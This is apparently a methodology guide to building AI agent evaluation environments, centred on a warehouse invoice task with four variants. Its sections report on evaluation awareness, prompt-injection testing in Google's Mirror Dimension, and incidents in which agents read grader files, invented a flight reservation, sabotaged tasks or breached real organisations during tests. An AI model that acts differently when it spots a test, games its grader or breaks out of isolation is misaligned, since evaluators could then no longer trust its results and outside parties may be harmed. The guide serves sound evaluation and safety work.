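After choosing the software, the tester still has to settle many small details, such as each file's timestamp and the text shown after login. Most come from default settings that nobody chose deliberately, but the agent still sees them. Even when these details are the same in every variant, they may raise or lower all the success rates, so the results may not hold in other environments. Any that differ between variants are confounds and can produce a Δ by themselves.

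### Small details that steer an agent

Microsoft's developer post *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (8 July 2026) describes running the same prompts for coding agents on Linux and Windows with four models. Several of the models chose .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux for the same task. The harness puts the operating system and the working directory in the system prompt, so the model has both before it does anything. When a prompt is as vague as "build a REST API", the operating system can determine which technology the agent uses, but a specific enough prompt overrides this effect.

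Account and folder names can also affect what agents do. In one test of which cloud provider agents prefer, the user account was called `azureuser`. The agent chose Azure, and Microsoft could not tell whether this was its usual preference or a response to the word "azure" in every path. In folders with names like `poc` or `test`, agents skipped authentication and hardcoded values, as if the program were temporary.

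The post gives no success rates or numbers of trials, so it shows that such cues can matter but not how much. Still, the precautions take little effort. Microsoft recommends neutral paths such as `/workspace/project`, fixed software versions and a manifest that lists the versions of the operating system, tools, model and harness. The manifest helps when scores change between runs because an extension updated itself. In the warehouse, no account, folder or machine name contains "test", "eval" or a variant's letter.

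### HTTP

For a website, the tester should fix the software version, the start address and the link depth, which is the number of links from the start page to the target page. An agent has three more chances to follow a wrong link when the target page is four links away than when it is one link away.

A common fault is an incorrect site address in the website's settings. Many web programs use this address to build redirects, and a tester who first installed the wiki on their own computer may have left it as `localhost`. After the login, the server then redirects the agent to `http://localhost:8080/`, which points to the agent's own container. The transcript shows a successful login followed by "connection refused". Changing the setting to the address that the agent uses for the site fixes the problem.

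If wiki sessions expire after 15 minutes, agents in a slower variant will have to log in again more often, so sessions should outlast the trial's time limit. The server may also return a cached copy of a page from before the setup script added the notice. The tester can often spot this from an `Age` header above zero or an old `Last-Modified` date, and should clear the cache after loading the content. The tester should also check status codes, because some programs return 404 for a missing page and others return 200 with an invitation to create it.

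The tester can also change a page on its way to the agent, as C-World does with tool replies. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) does this for a shop's website and changes only the configured elements, such as a price. This works well for a single page, but the wiki's search results would still show the old text unless the tester changed them too.

### Files

Files carry information besides their contents, and a setup script can easily make one file look different from the rest.

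| Property | How a difference arises | What the agent sees | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification time | The script writes one file again after the others | `ls -lt` lists it first | Set all the times after the last write |
| Ownership | Root creates one file and a staff account the others | `ls -l` shows a different owner | Set the same owner and permissions |
| Listing order | The script creates the files in another order | `find` may print them in another order | Use the same order and file system |
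| Encoding | The tester saves one file on Windows | A search for text at the end of a line fails | Use UTF-8 and the same line endings |
| Size | One price list has more rows | It stands out in a listing with sizes | Give every list the same length |

Leftover files can be worse, because they may contain the answer. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), a tool that prepared the code sometimes left backup copies of the files it changed. Agents opened these copies in 383 of 4,800 workspaces (8.0%). The researchers found these cases by searching the transcripts for commands that read `.orig` files. They detected no effect on the scores but still deleted the backups and repeated 672 runs.

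Permissions can expose the grader's files in the same way. In an early harness from *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), the agent ran as root and could read a folder that led to the reference patch. The researchers had told it to look in that folder for other files, and its first six tool calls did. They now recommend giving the agent and the grader separate storage and running the agent without root access. File names can also reveal too much, so *AppSci-Bench* (2026) gives its agent individual log files instead of the whole folder. The name `events-usersim.jsonl` would show that the customer is simulated.

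A leak also makes the agent's behaviour harder to interpret. In *how to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya describe a guessing game whose source code contained the path to the answer file. Some models read the file, but they may have thought the path was a deliberate part of the puzzle.

### APIs

The tester has to decide how much documentation to give the agent and where to put it. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) puts none in the prompt. The agent starts with three general tools, which list the systems, describe a system's tools and call a tool, and uses them to explore about 290 other tools. Putting the documentation in the prompt would save the agent this search, but the added text would stay in its context for the whole trial.

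A tester can check whether documentation is the problem by counting the mistakes that documentation should prevent. Pysklo and colleagues ran tasks with and without documentation and counted wrong endpoints and misused parameters. They measured these per test and as a share of all errors, since the share can fall just because agents make more mistakes of other kinds.

The API also needs a rule for requests that it does not understand. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched a commercial service for vice presidents at companies of a certain size and got these results:

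| Job title | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | none | 160,884 |

The service ignored the range written with a hyphen and returned everyone, yet all four replies had the success code 200. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on nine public APIs with documentation that misspelled one filter. Some APIs rejected the unknown name and others ignored it. A small documentation error can therefore cause an error message on one API and a plausible but wrong number on another. The warehouse API always rejects unknown parameters with a 422 response that includes the parameter's name.

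The wording of an error message can matter more than its code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, made tool calls fail and changed only the message. Five OpenAI models, which had no terminal or clock, continued from the same saved state. After an expired login, they recovered in 82% of trials when the message gave only the cause, but in 45% when it also included an instruction to run a terminal command. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%, even though it had a tool for logging in. After a rate limit, the models recovered in 6% of trials with "Wait before retrying." and in 88% when the message named the call to repeat.

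When the agent's own call was wrong, the wording of the error text changed recovery by at most four points. The warehouse agent has a command line and can wait, so it may recover better than these models did. The error texts should still be identical in all variants, because an agent in variant A uses the API more and a misleading error text would affect it more.

Rate limits usually apply to a token, so parallel trials that share one can slow each other down. The tester should give each trial its own copy of the API and check that the copy returns 429 when the agent exceeds the limit. One vendor in *SilentProbe* returned 400 instead, which could lead an agent to "correct" a valid request. The token also needs the same permissions (scope) in every variant. If it can't read `/notice` in variant A, the agent gets a 403 and the task is impossible.

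### SSH

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Harness is Not Secure*, use a setup similar to the warehouse's. Three containers share a private network, and the agent's container already has key-based SSH access. The server also has a key, the host key, which identifies it to the client. If the server's container creates a new host key each time it starts, the client will either ask the agent to confirm the key or, if it has an older key stored, refuse to connect. The tester can avoid both by creating one host key in advance and adding it to the agent's list of known hosts. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) uses fixed host keys and SSH's batch mode, in which the client reports an error instead of waiting for typed input. If the tester considers the first connection part of the factor, the confirmation prompt should stay.

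A successful login may print a banner and the time of the last login. An agent that starts at 09:00 and sees "Last login: Tue Sep 22 08:57" can infer that there was a login three minutes earlier, usually by the setup script. An agent is more likely to see this text if it opens an interactive session than if it sends a single command. Logins can also take several seconds if the server tries and fails to look up the client's name, which leaves a gap in the transcript before the first output. The tester can remove this gap by turning off the lookup.

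Environment variables (named values that programs read from their session) set in the container's configuration reach its main program but not necessarily an SSH session. A job may therefore run during setup but fail when the agent starts it, usually with "command not found" or a missing setting. The tester should run the job once through the same kind of session the agent uses. Harnesses can also add variables, and some software reacts to them. For example, the source code of Fuchsia (2026), a Google operating system, includes a tool that detects whether a program is running in an AI agent's environment.

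The shell history can reveal the test if it contains commands that the tester typed while building the task, and so can the process list, where `ps` may show a process called `grader.py`. To prevent this, testers can start from an image in which nobody has worked by hand and run the grader elsewhere.

Some differences come from using a container instead of a full machine. A typical container has no service manager, so `systemctl` fails, and it may lack a scheduler, system logs and common editors. An agent on the batch host may well check when the nightly job runs, so the host needs a working scheduler, a log and a text editor. If the task required restarting system services, a virtual machine would be the better choice.

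### What the services have to share

An agent can find the date in the system prompt, HTTP responses, file listings and the remote command line. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that the date reaches a model only as text, and that rules such as "do not deploy before the change freeze ends" depend on that date. If the wiki shows a September date and the batch host shows a December one, an agent may reasonably decide that a notice is out of date.

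Containers on one machine share its clock, so they agree with each other, but they show today's date instead of the scenario's. The tool libfaketime can change the time that programs read but, as *Themis* (2026) explains, not the modification times that the operating system writes to disk. A more reliable method is to run all the containers inside one virtual machine and set that machine's clock. The tester also has to turn off automatic time synchronisation, which would bring back today's date in the warehouse. In *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems* (2026), synchronisation brought back differences of more than 600 milliseconds after the researchers had aligned the clocks by hand.

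Every source of information has to follow the same date. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents on replayed news, limits both the article folders and the search tool to the current simulated day. An outside service would break this arrangement because it runs on real time. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) studied agents from an OpenAI evaluation that wrote to a public wiki without permission. The agents' internal clocks ran at different speeds, while the wiki stamped their edits with the real time.

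Each service also needs a name that resolves to the same address from every container. If the invoice job and the agent reach the orders API at different addresses, one may work while the other fails. Names can also reveal who is running the test. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the UK's AI Security Institute asked an agent to investigate its surroundings. The agent found the institute's name in network settings and security certificates, and worked out an employee's full name from a username in the container's DNS settings.

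The configuration should expose only the addresses that belong to the task. In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) had a language model write configurations for three applications. All three ran, one after a version update, but the configurations did not separate the networks or limit which ports other machines could reach. A similar mistake in the warehouse could let an agent read the orders directly from the database without using the API.

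Credentials can stop matching when two services store them separately. If the orders API creates a new token at every start but the batch host's image contains an old one, the agent copies the token correctly and still gets a 401. The setup script should create the token once and write it to both places.

The services then have to start in the right order. In the warehouse, the database comes first, then the orders API and finally the invoice job's first run. A health check can pass without testing anything useful. In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that an empty health check could pass their readiness stage, so they also test what the services do. They require services to stay ready for a period, because a program that keeps crashing may still respond when checked.

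The warehouse's checks run from the agent's container and repeat for 30 seconds. They log in to the wiki, open a price list, request the third page of orders, which should contain 20, and run a command over SSH. Skipping them could leave faults that lower the agent's score. In *WAREX* (2025), network errors cut an agent's success rate on WebArena from 12.4% to 3.7%. The checks leave traces, such as the last login time, which the setup script clears before the agent starts.

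### The warehouse specification

| Service | Settings |
|---|---|
| All four | Trial starts on 22 September 2026 at 09:00; fixed software versions; the agent's account is `ops` |
| Wiki | `wiki.warehouse.internal`; eight-hour sessions; pricing page one link from the start page; no page cache |
| File share | `/share/prices`, read-only for the agent; 20 lists of equal size with the same owner, encoding and modification time |
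| Orders API | `orders.warehouse.internal`; 50 orders per page; 100 requests a minute; documentation at `/docs`; a token that can read orders and the notice and post totals |
| Batch host | `batch.warehouse.internal`; known host key; no banner; empty shell history; working scheduler; settings and token in `/srv/invoice` |

The job reads its prices from the file share, so the batch host needs access to the share too. If `ops` could open the share from that host, an agent in variant F could read the file share's notice over SSH. So only the job's own account can open the share on the batch host, while `ops` can edit the settings and start the job.

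Even with this specification, a careless setup can give away the answer:

| Giveaway | How it got there | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| `pl-07.csv` is the newest file on the share | The tester corrected a price after creating all 20 lists | Give all the lists the same modification time |
| In variant H, the wiki's "Recent changes" page lists an edit to the pricing page | The script created the page with the filler notice and then replaced it | Create the page with its final text |
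| The shell history on the batch host contains a command that changes `pl-13.csv` to `pl-07.csv` | The tester tried out the reference solution there | Try it in a separate copy and discard that copy |

The wiki edit draws attention to the notice only in variant H, so it could make SSH look harder than it is. The file time and the shell history are present in all four variants and let an agent guess the name without reading any notice, which pushes Δ towards zero. An automatic comparison of the variants would reveal the wiki edit but not the other two. The tester can find those by searching the transcripts for agents that entered `pl-07.csv` before opening the notice that names it.

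## Making the environment believable while keeping it isolated

An agent that finds no shortcut to the answer may still notice that the warehouse is not a real company. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. An agent that thinks the orders API is fake might invent a total instead of rerunning the job, while one that suspects a test might check its work more carefully than usual.

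In a comparison between variants, the trouble starts when one looks more artificial than the other. Let *a* be the share of trials in which the agent treats the task as a test, *q* its success rate in those trials and *p* its success rate in the others. Its overall success rate in a variant is then:

(1 − *a*) × *p* + *a* × *q*

Suppose that *p* is 80% and *q* is 40% in both H and S, so the remote shell makes no difference by itself. If the agent treats H as a test in 5% of trials and S in 30%, it succeeds 78% of the time in H and 68% in S. The entire 10-point gap arises because the agent treats S as a test more often, but it could be mistaken for an effect of SSH.

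### How often models recognise a test

*WARP* measured whether models recognized that they were being tested, using 4,608 trials by six models on four benchmarks. The benchmarks test whether agents resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. When asked what a trial was for, the models classed over half of the trials on every benchmark as tests. On three of the four benchmarks, models also raised the possibility without being asked.

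The researchers then added an explicit cue that the situation was an evaluation. On DoomArena, one of the four benchmarks, this lowered the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while a neutral cue of the same length did not. Agents that know they are being tested therefore look safer on this benchmark than they otherwise would. An odd folder name is a much weaker hint than an explicit statement, so its effect could be considerably smaller.

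The "over half" figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often models mistake real work for a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made that comparison in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They collected records of the institute's own work with Claude Code, had a language model summarise the tasks, and then ran the same tasks in a simulation built on Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and writes the tool replies for the model under test.

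The researchers showed three Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to come from a test. Most of the models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, reached 62%. When asked about one transcript at a time, the models called real transcripts tests about as often as simulated ones.

Added realism accounts for part of this result. Petri on its own can produce suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake replies. Souly and colleagues therefore inspected the requests that Claude Code sends to its model and copied Claude Code's tools and context management. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the improved version less test-like than the original Petri in 74% of comparisons.

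The same improvements did not disguise tests in which the model had an opportunity to sabotage safety research. All three Claude models could distinguish these trials from real work, and they often cited the high stakes. Souly and colleagues separate awareness that comes from the environment, such as an implausible tool reply, from awareness that comes from the task. Better servers can reduce only the first kind. Correcting an invoice job is ordinary work, so the environment is the main concern in the warehouse.

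They also counted how often the models mentioned a possible test without a prompt, across all the test scenarios:

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These figures don't measure how often the models believed they were being tested, because the models often raised the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning, so its silence is just as hard to interpret. All the models in the study date from 2025, and Souly and colleagues expect more capable ones to recognise such tests more easily.

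Another way to add realism is to start from real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two ways to do this. LURE replays a real agent session and adds the test's request at the end. Deployment simulations take the openings of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and have a new model continue them. Their awareness rates come close to those in ordinary traffic.

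The same paper reports that audits of Gemini agents with a tool called Gram found almost no sabotage once the environments were more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave. Because both changed together, the result does not show the effect of realism alone. The agents may have sabotaged less because there was no longer an obvious test to play along with, or because they had less encouragement to misbehave.

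### Faults that look like a test

Most multi-service environments have to be built from scratch, so their realism depends on small decisions about data and addresses. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea made those decisions. The institutes tested whether agents using three different models would expose sensitive data during 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding employees and answering customers. Each institute built its own environment and ran every model ten times on every task, for 720 trials in total.

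Most of the services, including GitLab and a blog server, ran locally. The institutes masked local domains and file paths, and set timestamps to fit the story. They also left irrelevant files and history in place, so the agents had to decide what to read. Slack was difficult to reproduce, so the agents used a real Slack workspace.

Agents rarely said they were in a simulation, and did so only in a task that involved booking a flight on a website. In one trial, the site rejected the card details, so the agent concluded that it was a test or demo site and looked for a test payment button. In another, the booking site did not open, and the agent decided to make up the reservation and add the flights to the calendar.

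Both agents reached this conclusion after something had gone wrong. A fault can therefore block the agent and also make it suspect that the work is not real. If the warehouse wiki failed to load in some trials of variant H, the agent might invent totals in those trials, and the tester might blame the web interface rather than the loading failures.

Baek and colleagues had people review 10% of the transcripts, then searched other transcripts for the unusual behaviours the reviewers had found. This supports the claim that agents rarely expressed suspicion openly, but they may have had suspicions that they did not write down.

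Their results also show that two realistic versions of the same task can produce different results. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of trials in Singapore's environment but in only 35.0% in Korea's. A tester should therefore build H and S from the same environment, even if two separate ones look equally believable.

### Mirror Dimension

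Google's Chrome security team faced a harder version of this problem because its agents have to visit well-known websites. *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes the team's closed copy of the web, which contains thousands of simulated websites. The team uses it to test Chrome's auto browse feature, in which an agent visits sites and fills in forms for the user.

The simplest design would put all of them under one test domain, but the address of the simulated YouTube would then begin with something like `fake-sandbox-sites`. Google found that sending the agent to such an address made it suspect a test. Mirror Dimension keeps the real addresses and works as follows:

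1. The agent opens `https://www.youtube.com` in a Chrome browser without a visible window. The browser runs in gVisor, a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the machine.
2. The sandbox captures the connection before it reaches the internet and sends it to a local proxy, a program that answers in place of the real site.
3. The proxy creates a certificate for that address. A certificate is the digital proof that a site is genuine, and Chrome would normally block a site whose certificate came from an unknown issuer. Google avoids this by installing its own issuer as trusted in the sandboxed browser.
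4. The proxy returns a synthetic site that remembers what the agent has done. In a shop, for example, the cart keeps its contents while the agent moves to another page.
5. The next trial starts from the same clean state.

Language-model agents also build the sites. A person describes what a user should be able to do, and a research agent turns this into a specification, such as one for a shop with filters, coupon codes and a multi-step checkout. A builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then click through the site and report faults, including forms that accept invalid input and layouts that break at certain screen sizes. Google builds working sites because agents often notice when a page is static or half-finished.

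The team also uses the environment to test prompt injection, and can hide instructions in text, images or a page's accessibility labels. The server needs an identifier to select which attack to insert. According to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026), Google first put this identifier in the page address, but models often detected it and inferred that they were in a test. Google now sends it in an HTTP request header, a line of information that accompanies the request, so it no longer appears in the address. The pipeline produces more than 1,000 attack variants a day for each engineer, over 30 times the manual rate.

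An HTTP header can hide the variant identifier from an agent that sees only a browser window, but the warehouse agent also has a command line, where it can print headers and inspect certificates. If several variants share one wiki server, a proxy outside the agent's container should add the identifier. Giving each trial its own containers is simpler, because then no request needs an identifier.

Certificates need similar care if the wiki uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP. Many companies issue certificates for their internal sites, so the issuer's name should be the warehouse company's, not the tester's. The tester should also make both the browser and the command-line programs trust the issuer, since they often keep separate lists of trusted issuers. Otherwise the wiki may open in the browser but fail with a certificate error on the command line, which would make variant H harder for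 agents that fetch pages from the command line.

The warehouse's own addresses end in `.internal`, so nobody expects them to exist on the public web. A tester would need Google's method only if the task included a public site, such as a delivery company's tracking page.

### Checking whether one variant looks more artificial

To compare awareness between variants, the tester needs a rule for what counts as awareness. *Trilemma* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated workplace, counts reasoning that treats the world as constructed for observation. This includes calling the situation a test, mentioning a grader or designer, treating the company as fictional, and working out what will earn a good score. Words such as "evaluate" are not enough by themselves, because an agent may use them for an ordinary part of the job. In the warehouse, "I should test the new total" would not count, but "the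 grader probably checks the settings line" would.

A language model can apply this rule to every transcript from H and S without seeing the success results. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a scanner that can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Keeping the uncertain cases separate is useful because a variant may produce more doubt without producing more firm statements.

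The same paper has a second check that does not depend on what the agent says. A judge model receives one test transcript and one real transcript and decides which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the test transcript. A rate of 50% would mean the judge cannot tell the two apart. The researchers used 30 real sessions, ten of which contained misbehaviour, so the judge could not treat misbehaviour as a sign of a test.

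A tester could compare the warehouse transcripts with a company's real sessions in this way. If H won 45% of its comparisons and S only 25%, something in S would look less real, and the judge's explanations might show what. The cause may be an empty log on the batch host, which the tester can fix. It may also be the remote shell itself, if the judge associates command lines with tests. The same suspicion could then arise in real use, and the tester has to decide whether to treat it as part of the factor being tested.

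To measure how much the agent's success depends on awareness of being tested, the tester can follow *WARP* and run both variants with an added sentence that calls the task a test, then again with a neutral sentence of the same length. If the explicit statement hardly changes the success rate, a weaker hint in one variant is unlikely to explain a large Δ, although an agent may react differently to suspecting a test than to being told about one.

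Removing the trials in which an agent mentions a test can bias the comparison. In Baek and colleagues' examples, the remarks followed errors, so removing such trials would mostly remove failures, and more of them from the variant with more errors. The tester should keep every trial and report the awareness rate beside the success rate.

Restarting causes a similar problem. When the model under test shows awareness, Petri can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. Souly and colleagues found less awareness in the final version of each conversation than across all the versions, so they reported both. A tester who reruns trials in which the model showed awareness, and keeps only the last attempt, will also underestimate awareness.

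### How closed the environment should be

A believable environment invites the agent to act as it would at work, including with commands that could damage a real system. Isolation limits what those commands can reach. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three parts:

- **Tooling** covers which tools the model has and whether it can run code.
- **Host** isolation keeps the agent from affecting the machine that runs the environment.
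- **Network** isolation controls which outside systems the agent can reach.

The toolkit works with Inspect, the institute's open-source program for running evaluations. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests, so the model can work in an environment without an internet connection. By contrast, a harness that runs inside the agent's container needs at least one route out, to the model's provider.

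The toolkit offers three kinds of host: Docker Compose for groups of containers, Kubernetes for larger environments that grow and shrink, and Proxmox for virtual machines in high-risk tests. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate option, the microVM, which DeepSeek uses for security tasks. A microVM is a small virtual machine that has a stronger boundary than a container but needs more memory and starts more slowly.

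The network offers four main levels of isolation:

| Level | What the agent can reach | Realism | Whether the agent can solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside network | Only the environment's services | Normal for a restricted server, but strange if the task mentions public websites | Only if everything it needs is already inside |
| Allow-list | Those services and a few named outside sites | Similar to a company firewall | Yes, if the list includes every necessary site |
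| Intercepting proxy | Synthetic sites at real addresses | High until the agent looks for a page that nobody built | Only if the synthetic sites contain what it needs |
| Open internet | Any public site | Highest | Usually, but a site may change or already contain the answer |

An allow-list can be quite specific. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a container's rules permit PyPI, which supplies Python packages, and block NPM, which supplies JavaScript packages. An agent that needs a Python library can install it, but one that decides to rewrite the program in JavaScript may be unable to get the necessary packages. The rules make the JavaScript solution harder, although the task's instruction doesn't mention them.

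DeepSeek's platform applies the list separately to each sandbox. It checks the address, port and protocol of the traffic and rejects anything not on the list. The training program can change the rules between stages of a task. A tester could use this to install software during setup and then close the connection before the agent starts.

The level and the list have to be the same in every variant, unless network access is the factor being tested, as it may be in a study of restricted permissions. Suppose the tester opens PyPI in variant H to install a browser tool and forgets to close it. An agent in H can install a missing program, while an agent in S gets a connection error. Δ would then mix the effect of the notice's location with the effect of being able to install more software. The connection error could also make the agent in S suspect a test, as the failed booking site did.

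The same applies to the host. If H ran in containers and S in virtual machines, the agent might find a working service manager in only one of them. Startup times would also differ, which could matter in trials with a time limit.

The warehouse task doesn't need an outside network, so none of the four variants has one. This fits the story, since a company may well keep its internal machines off the internet. The agent's container includes a browser, an SSH client and common command-line programs. An agent that tries to download another program will get an error, so the tester should count these attempts in each variant and add any program that agents often look for.

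### When agents under test reach real systems

Isolation does not always hold. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) attributes an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to a group of OpenAI's own agents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines another incident that month, in which models took unsanctioned actions during the institute's cyber evaluations.

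Misconfigured isolation differs from internet access granted on purpose because the tester believes the environment is closed and may have written the task on that assumption. An instruction to investigate every machine on the network is harmless if all the machines belong to the test, but not if one belongs to somebody else. The results are also unreliable, because the agent may have had information or routes that the tester did not know about. The tester should stop the trials, correct the fault and repeat every variant it could have affected.

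UK AISI says many of its evaluations require outside services that it does not control, for example when an agent has to browse documentation or work with a code repository. The tester can plan for this access, but the agent may still send sensitive information to an outside service. The environment should contain no real passwords or personal data, and the tester should record what leaves it. A success rate measured this way applies to an agent with internet access.

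Such incidents are harder to interpret when the agent believes it is in a simulation, because it may be wrong. UK AISI notes that some models state this belief even in ordinary use. It recommends that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, meaning a failure to follow the intended goals, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If a warehouse agent deletes other jobs on the batch host and writes that "this is only a sandbox", the tester should record both the deletion and the remark, because the agent might make the same mistake on a company's real server.

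Before the first trial, the tester should try to connect from every container to a harmless outside address that they control, and stop the setup if any attempt succeeds. Checking only the agent's own container is not enough, because the agent can also run commands on the batch host.

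## Generating variants and checking that nothing else changed

The warehouse now has hundreds of details that should be the same in variants H, F, A and S, from the times on its files to the rules of its network. A tester who builds each variant by hand will probably get at least one of them wrong. It is safer to describe the environment once, generate every variant from that description and compare the results automatically:

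1. Write one base specification for everything the variants share.
2. Give each variant a short override that contains only the factor.
3. Build all the variants from the same fixed images.
4. Record what an agent could observe in each variant. This record is the manifest.
5. Compare the manifests and explain every difference.
6. Check in each trial that the intended difference was present. This is the manipulation check.
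7. Start every trial from a new copy.

### One specification with small overrides

An Inspect Cyber configuration file already has this structure. Its general settings include the sandbox (the containers and their network), the files to copy in and the setup script. Each variant inherits these settings, except where it sets its own value. The UK AI Security Institute, which develops the tool, suggests using variants to change the agent's prompt or the actions available to it.

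For the warehouse, H and S could look like this, without the settings for grading:

```yaml
name: warehouse
sandbox:
  type: docker
  config: compose.yaml
setup: setup.sh
variants:
  H:
    prompt: &task "Last night's invoice total is wrong. ..."
    files:
      wiki:/seed/notice.txt: fact.txt
      share:/share/prices/notice.txt: filler.txt
      orders:/seed/notice.txt: filler.txt
      batch:/srv/invoice/notice.txt: filler.txt
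  S:
    prompt: *task
    files:
      wiki:/seed/notice.txt: filler.txt
      share:/share/prices/notice.txt: filler.txt
      orders:/seed/notice.txt: filler.txt
      batch:/srv/invoice/notice.txt: fact.txt
```

Each line under `files` lists a destination, which starts with the service's name, and then the file on the tester's computer that goes there. On the share and the batch host, the notices are ordinary files. The wiki and the orders API each need a small loader to publish the text after the file arrives.

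The manual lists the prompt among the variant's settings, so both variants need one. Typing it twice could introduce small differences, so the example defines it once as `&task` and reuses it as `*task`, a standard feature of YAML.

Both variants also list all four notices, although two are the same in both. A variant's metadata replaces only the overlapping fields of the general metadata, but the manual doesn't specify whether this is also true of files. If a variant's file list replaces the general one completely, notices that appear only in the general list will be missing.

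Inheritance makes accidental differences less likely but doesn't rule them out, because a variant can override almost everything, including the containers. Users also have to check which variants they are running. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cybench*, a set of security challenges that uses Inspect Cyber, runs only the `hard` variants by default, so two Cybench scores may come from different variants.

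### Fixed images and tools

The example configuration in the manual starts the agent's container from `ubuntu:latest`. The image's publisher can move the `latest` tag to a newer image at any time. If a tester downloads the image for H on Monday and for S on Friday, the two variants may have different versions of the same command-line programs.

A digest avoids this. It is a hash, a short string computed from the image's contents, so a changed image has a different digest. A configuration that requests `ubuntu@sha256:` followed by the digest always gets the same image. The tester should also build the warehouse's own images only once, because a second build may download newer packages.

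*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents answer questions using more than 8,000 API functions and several document collections. The programs for all four of its containers are in one image, and a setting at startup selects the group of tasks. All the groups therefore run byte-identical code, and any update reaches all of them. The data is in a separate folder that the containers can read but not change.

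The model's tools can still change, for example when a programmer renames an argument. For each group and subject area, Naik and colleagues store a SHA-256 hash of the tools' names and input schemas, which define the arguments each tool accepts. The tool server and the program running the test both check this hash before the first question, and a mismatch stops the run. Stopping is better than warning, because a tester may not notice a warning until after paying for hundreds of trials.

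The hash covers only names and input schemas, so it would stay the same if a tool started to return dates in another format. A different hash also doesn't show what changed, so a tester should store the full schemas too. Identical code does not make the four groups of tasks equally hard, since they contain different questions.

### Generating different amounts of state

Varying some factors takes more than swapping a file. To test how the amount of stored information affects an agent, a tester has to create small and large versions of the same environment. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) does this with templates and generators for 15 tasks adapted from The Tool Decathlon.

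In one task, the agent collects exam details from a course website and from emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet. The researchers wrote templates for courses, exams, announcements and emails. A generator fills them in according to settings such as the number of courses and the share of exams announced by email. It can also add exceptions, like courses without an exam. The instruction to the agent stays the same in every variant.

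To measure an environment's size, the researchers run a script that calls the tools and collects all the output an agent would need to read. They then count the text tokens in that output (the short pieces of text that a model processes, not the orders API's token). They created environments of seven sizes, from 8K to 256K tokens, with five random versions of each task at each size. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of the tasks at the smallest size and 14.7% at the largest, while GPT-5.2's completion rate fell from 72.0% to 21.3%.

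The work changes with the size of the state, even when the instruction stays the same. In one failed trial, the agent read the first 100 products in a shop, found none that met the criteria and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. In a smaller shop, one request might have returned every product, so a larger state can also test whether the agent asks for the next page.

The largest environments exceed some models' context limits. Claude Opus 4.5 could take in 200K tokens, and the harness dropped the oldest text when the input exceeded a model's limit. At 256K, Claude's result therefore reflects both the difficulty of using a long context and the loss of part of it. But its success rate had already fallen to 65.3% at 64K, so the limit is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

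Random generators can introduce another difference. Suppose the warehouse's generator draws all its random numbers from one sequence, choosing all the lists' start dates before their prices. With 200 lists instead of 20, it uses more numbers for the dates, so every price changes too. The tester should generate the original 20 lists first and create the other 180 from a separate sequence. Matching hashes for the first 20 files in both variants would confirm that only the number of lists changed.

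### Changing tools and data together

Changes to real software usually affect several parts at once. Adding a wishlist to a shop, for example, requires new records, new tools and links to the shop's customers and products. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ProEvolve, a program that represents an environment as a graph to keep such changes consistent. Each point in the graph is a data field, such as a customer number, and each arrow is either a relation between fields or a tool that leads from one field to another.

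ProEvolve changes the graph in three ways:

- **Completion** adds the fields and tools for a new feature, such as the wishlist.
- **Saturation** adds a shortcut. If an agent needs several steps to get from a customer through the orders to the products, a new tool returns the purchased products directly.
- **Deprecation** removes fields or tools, as when a service closes.

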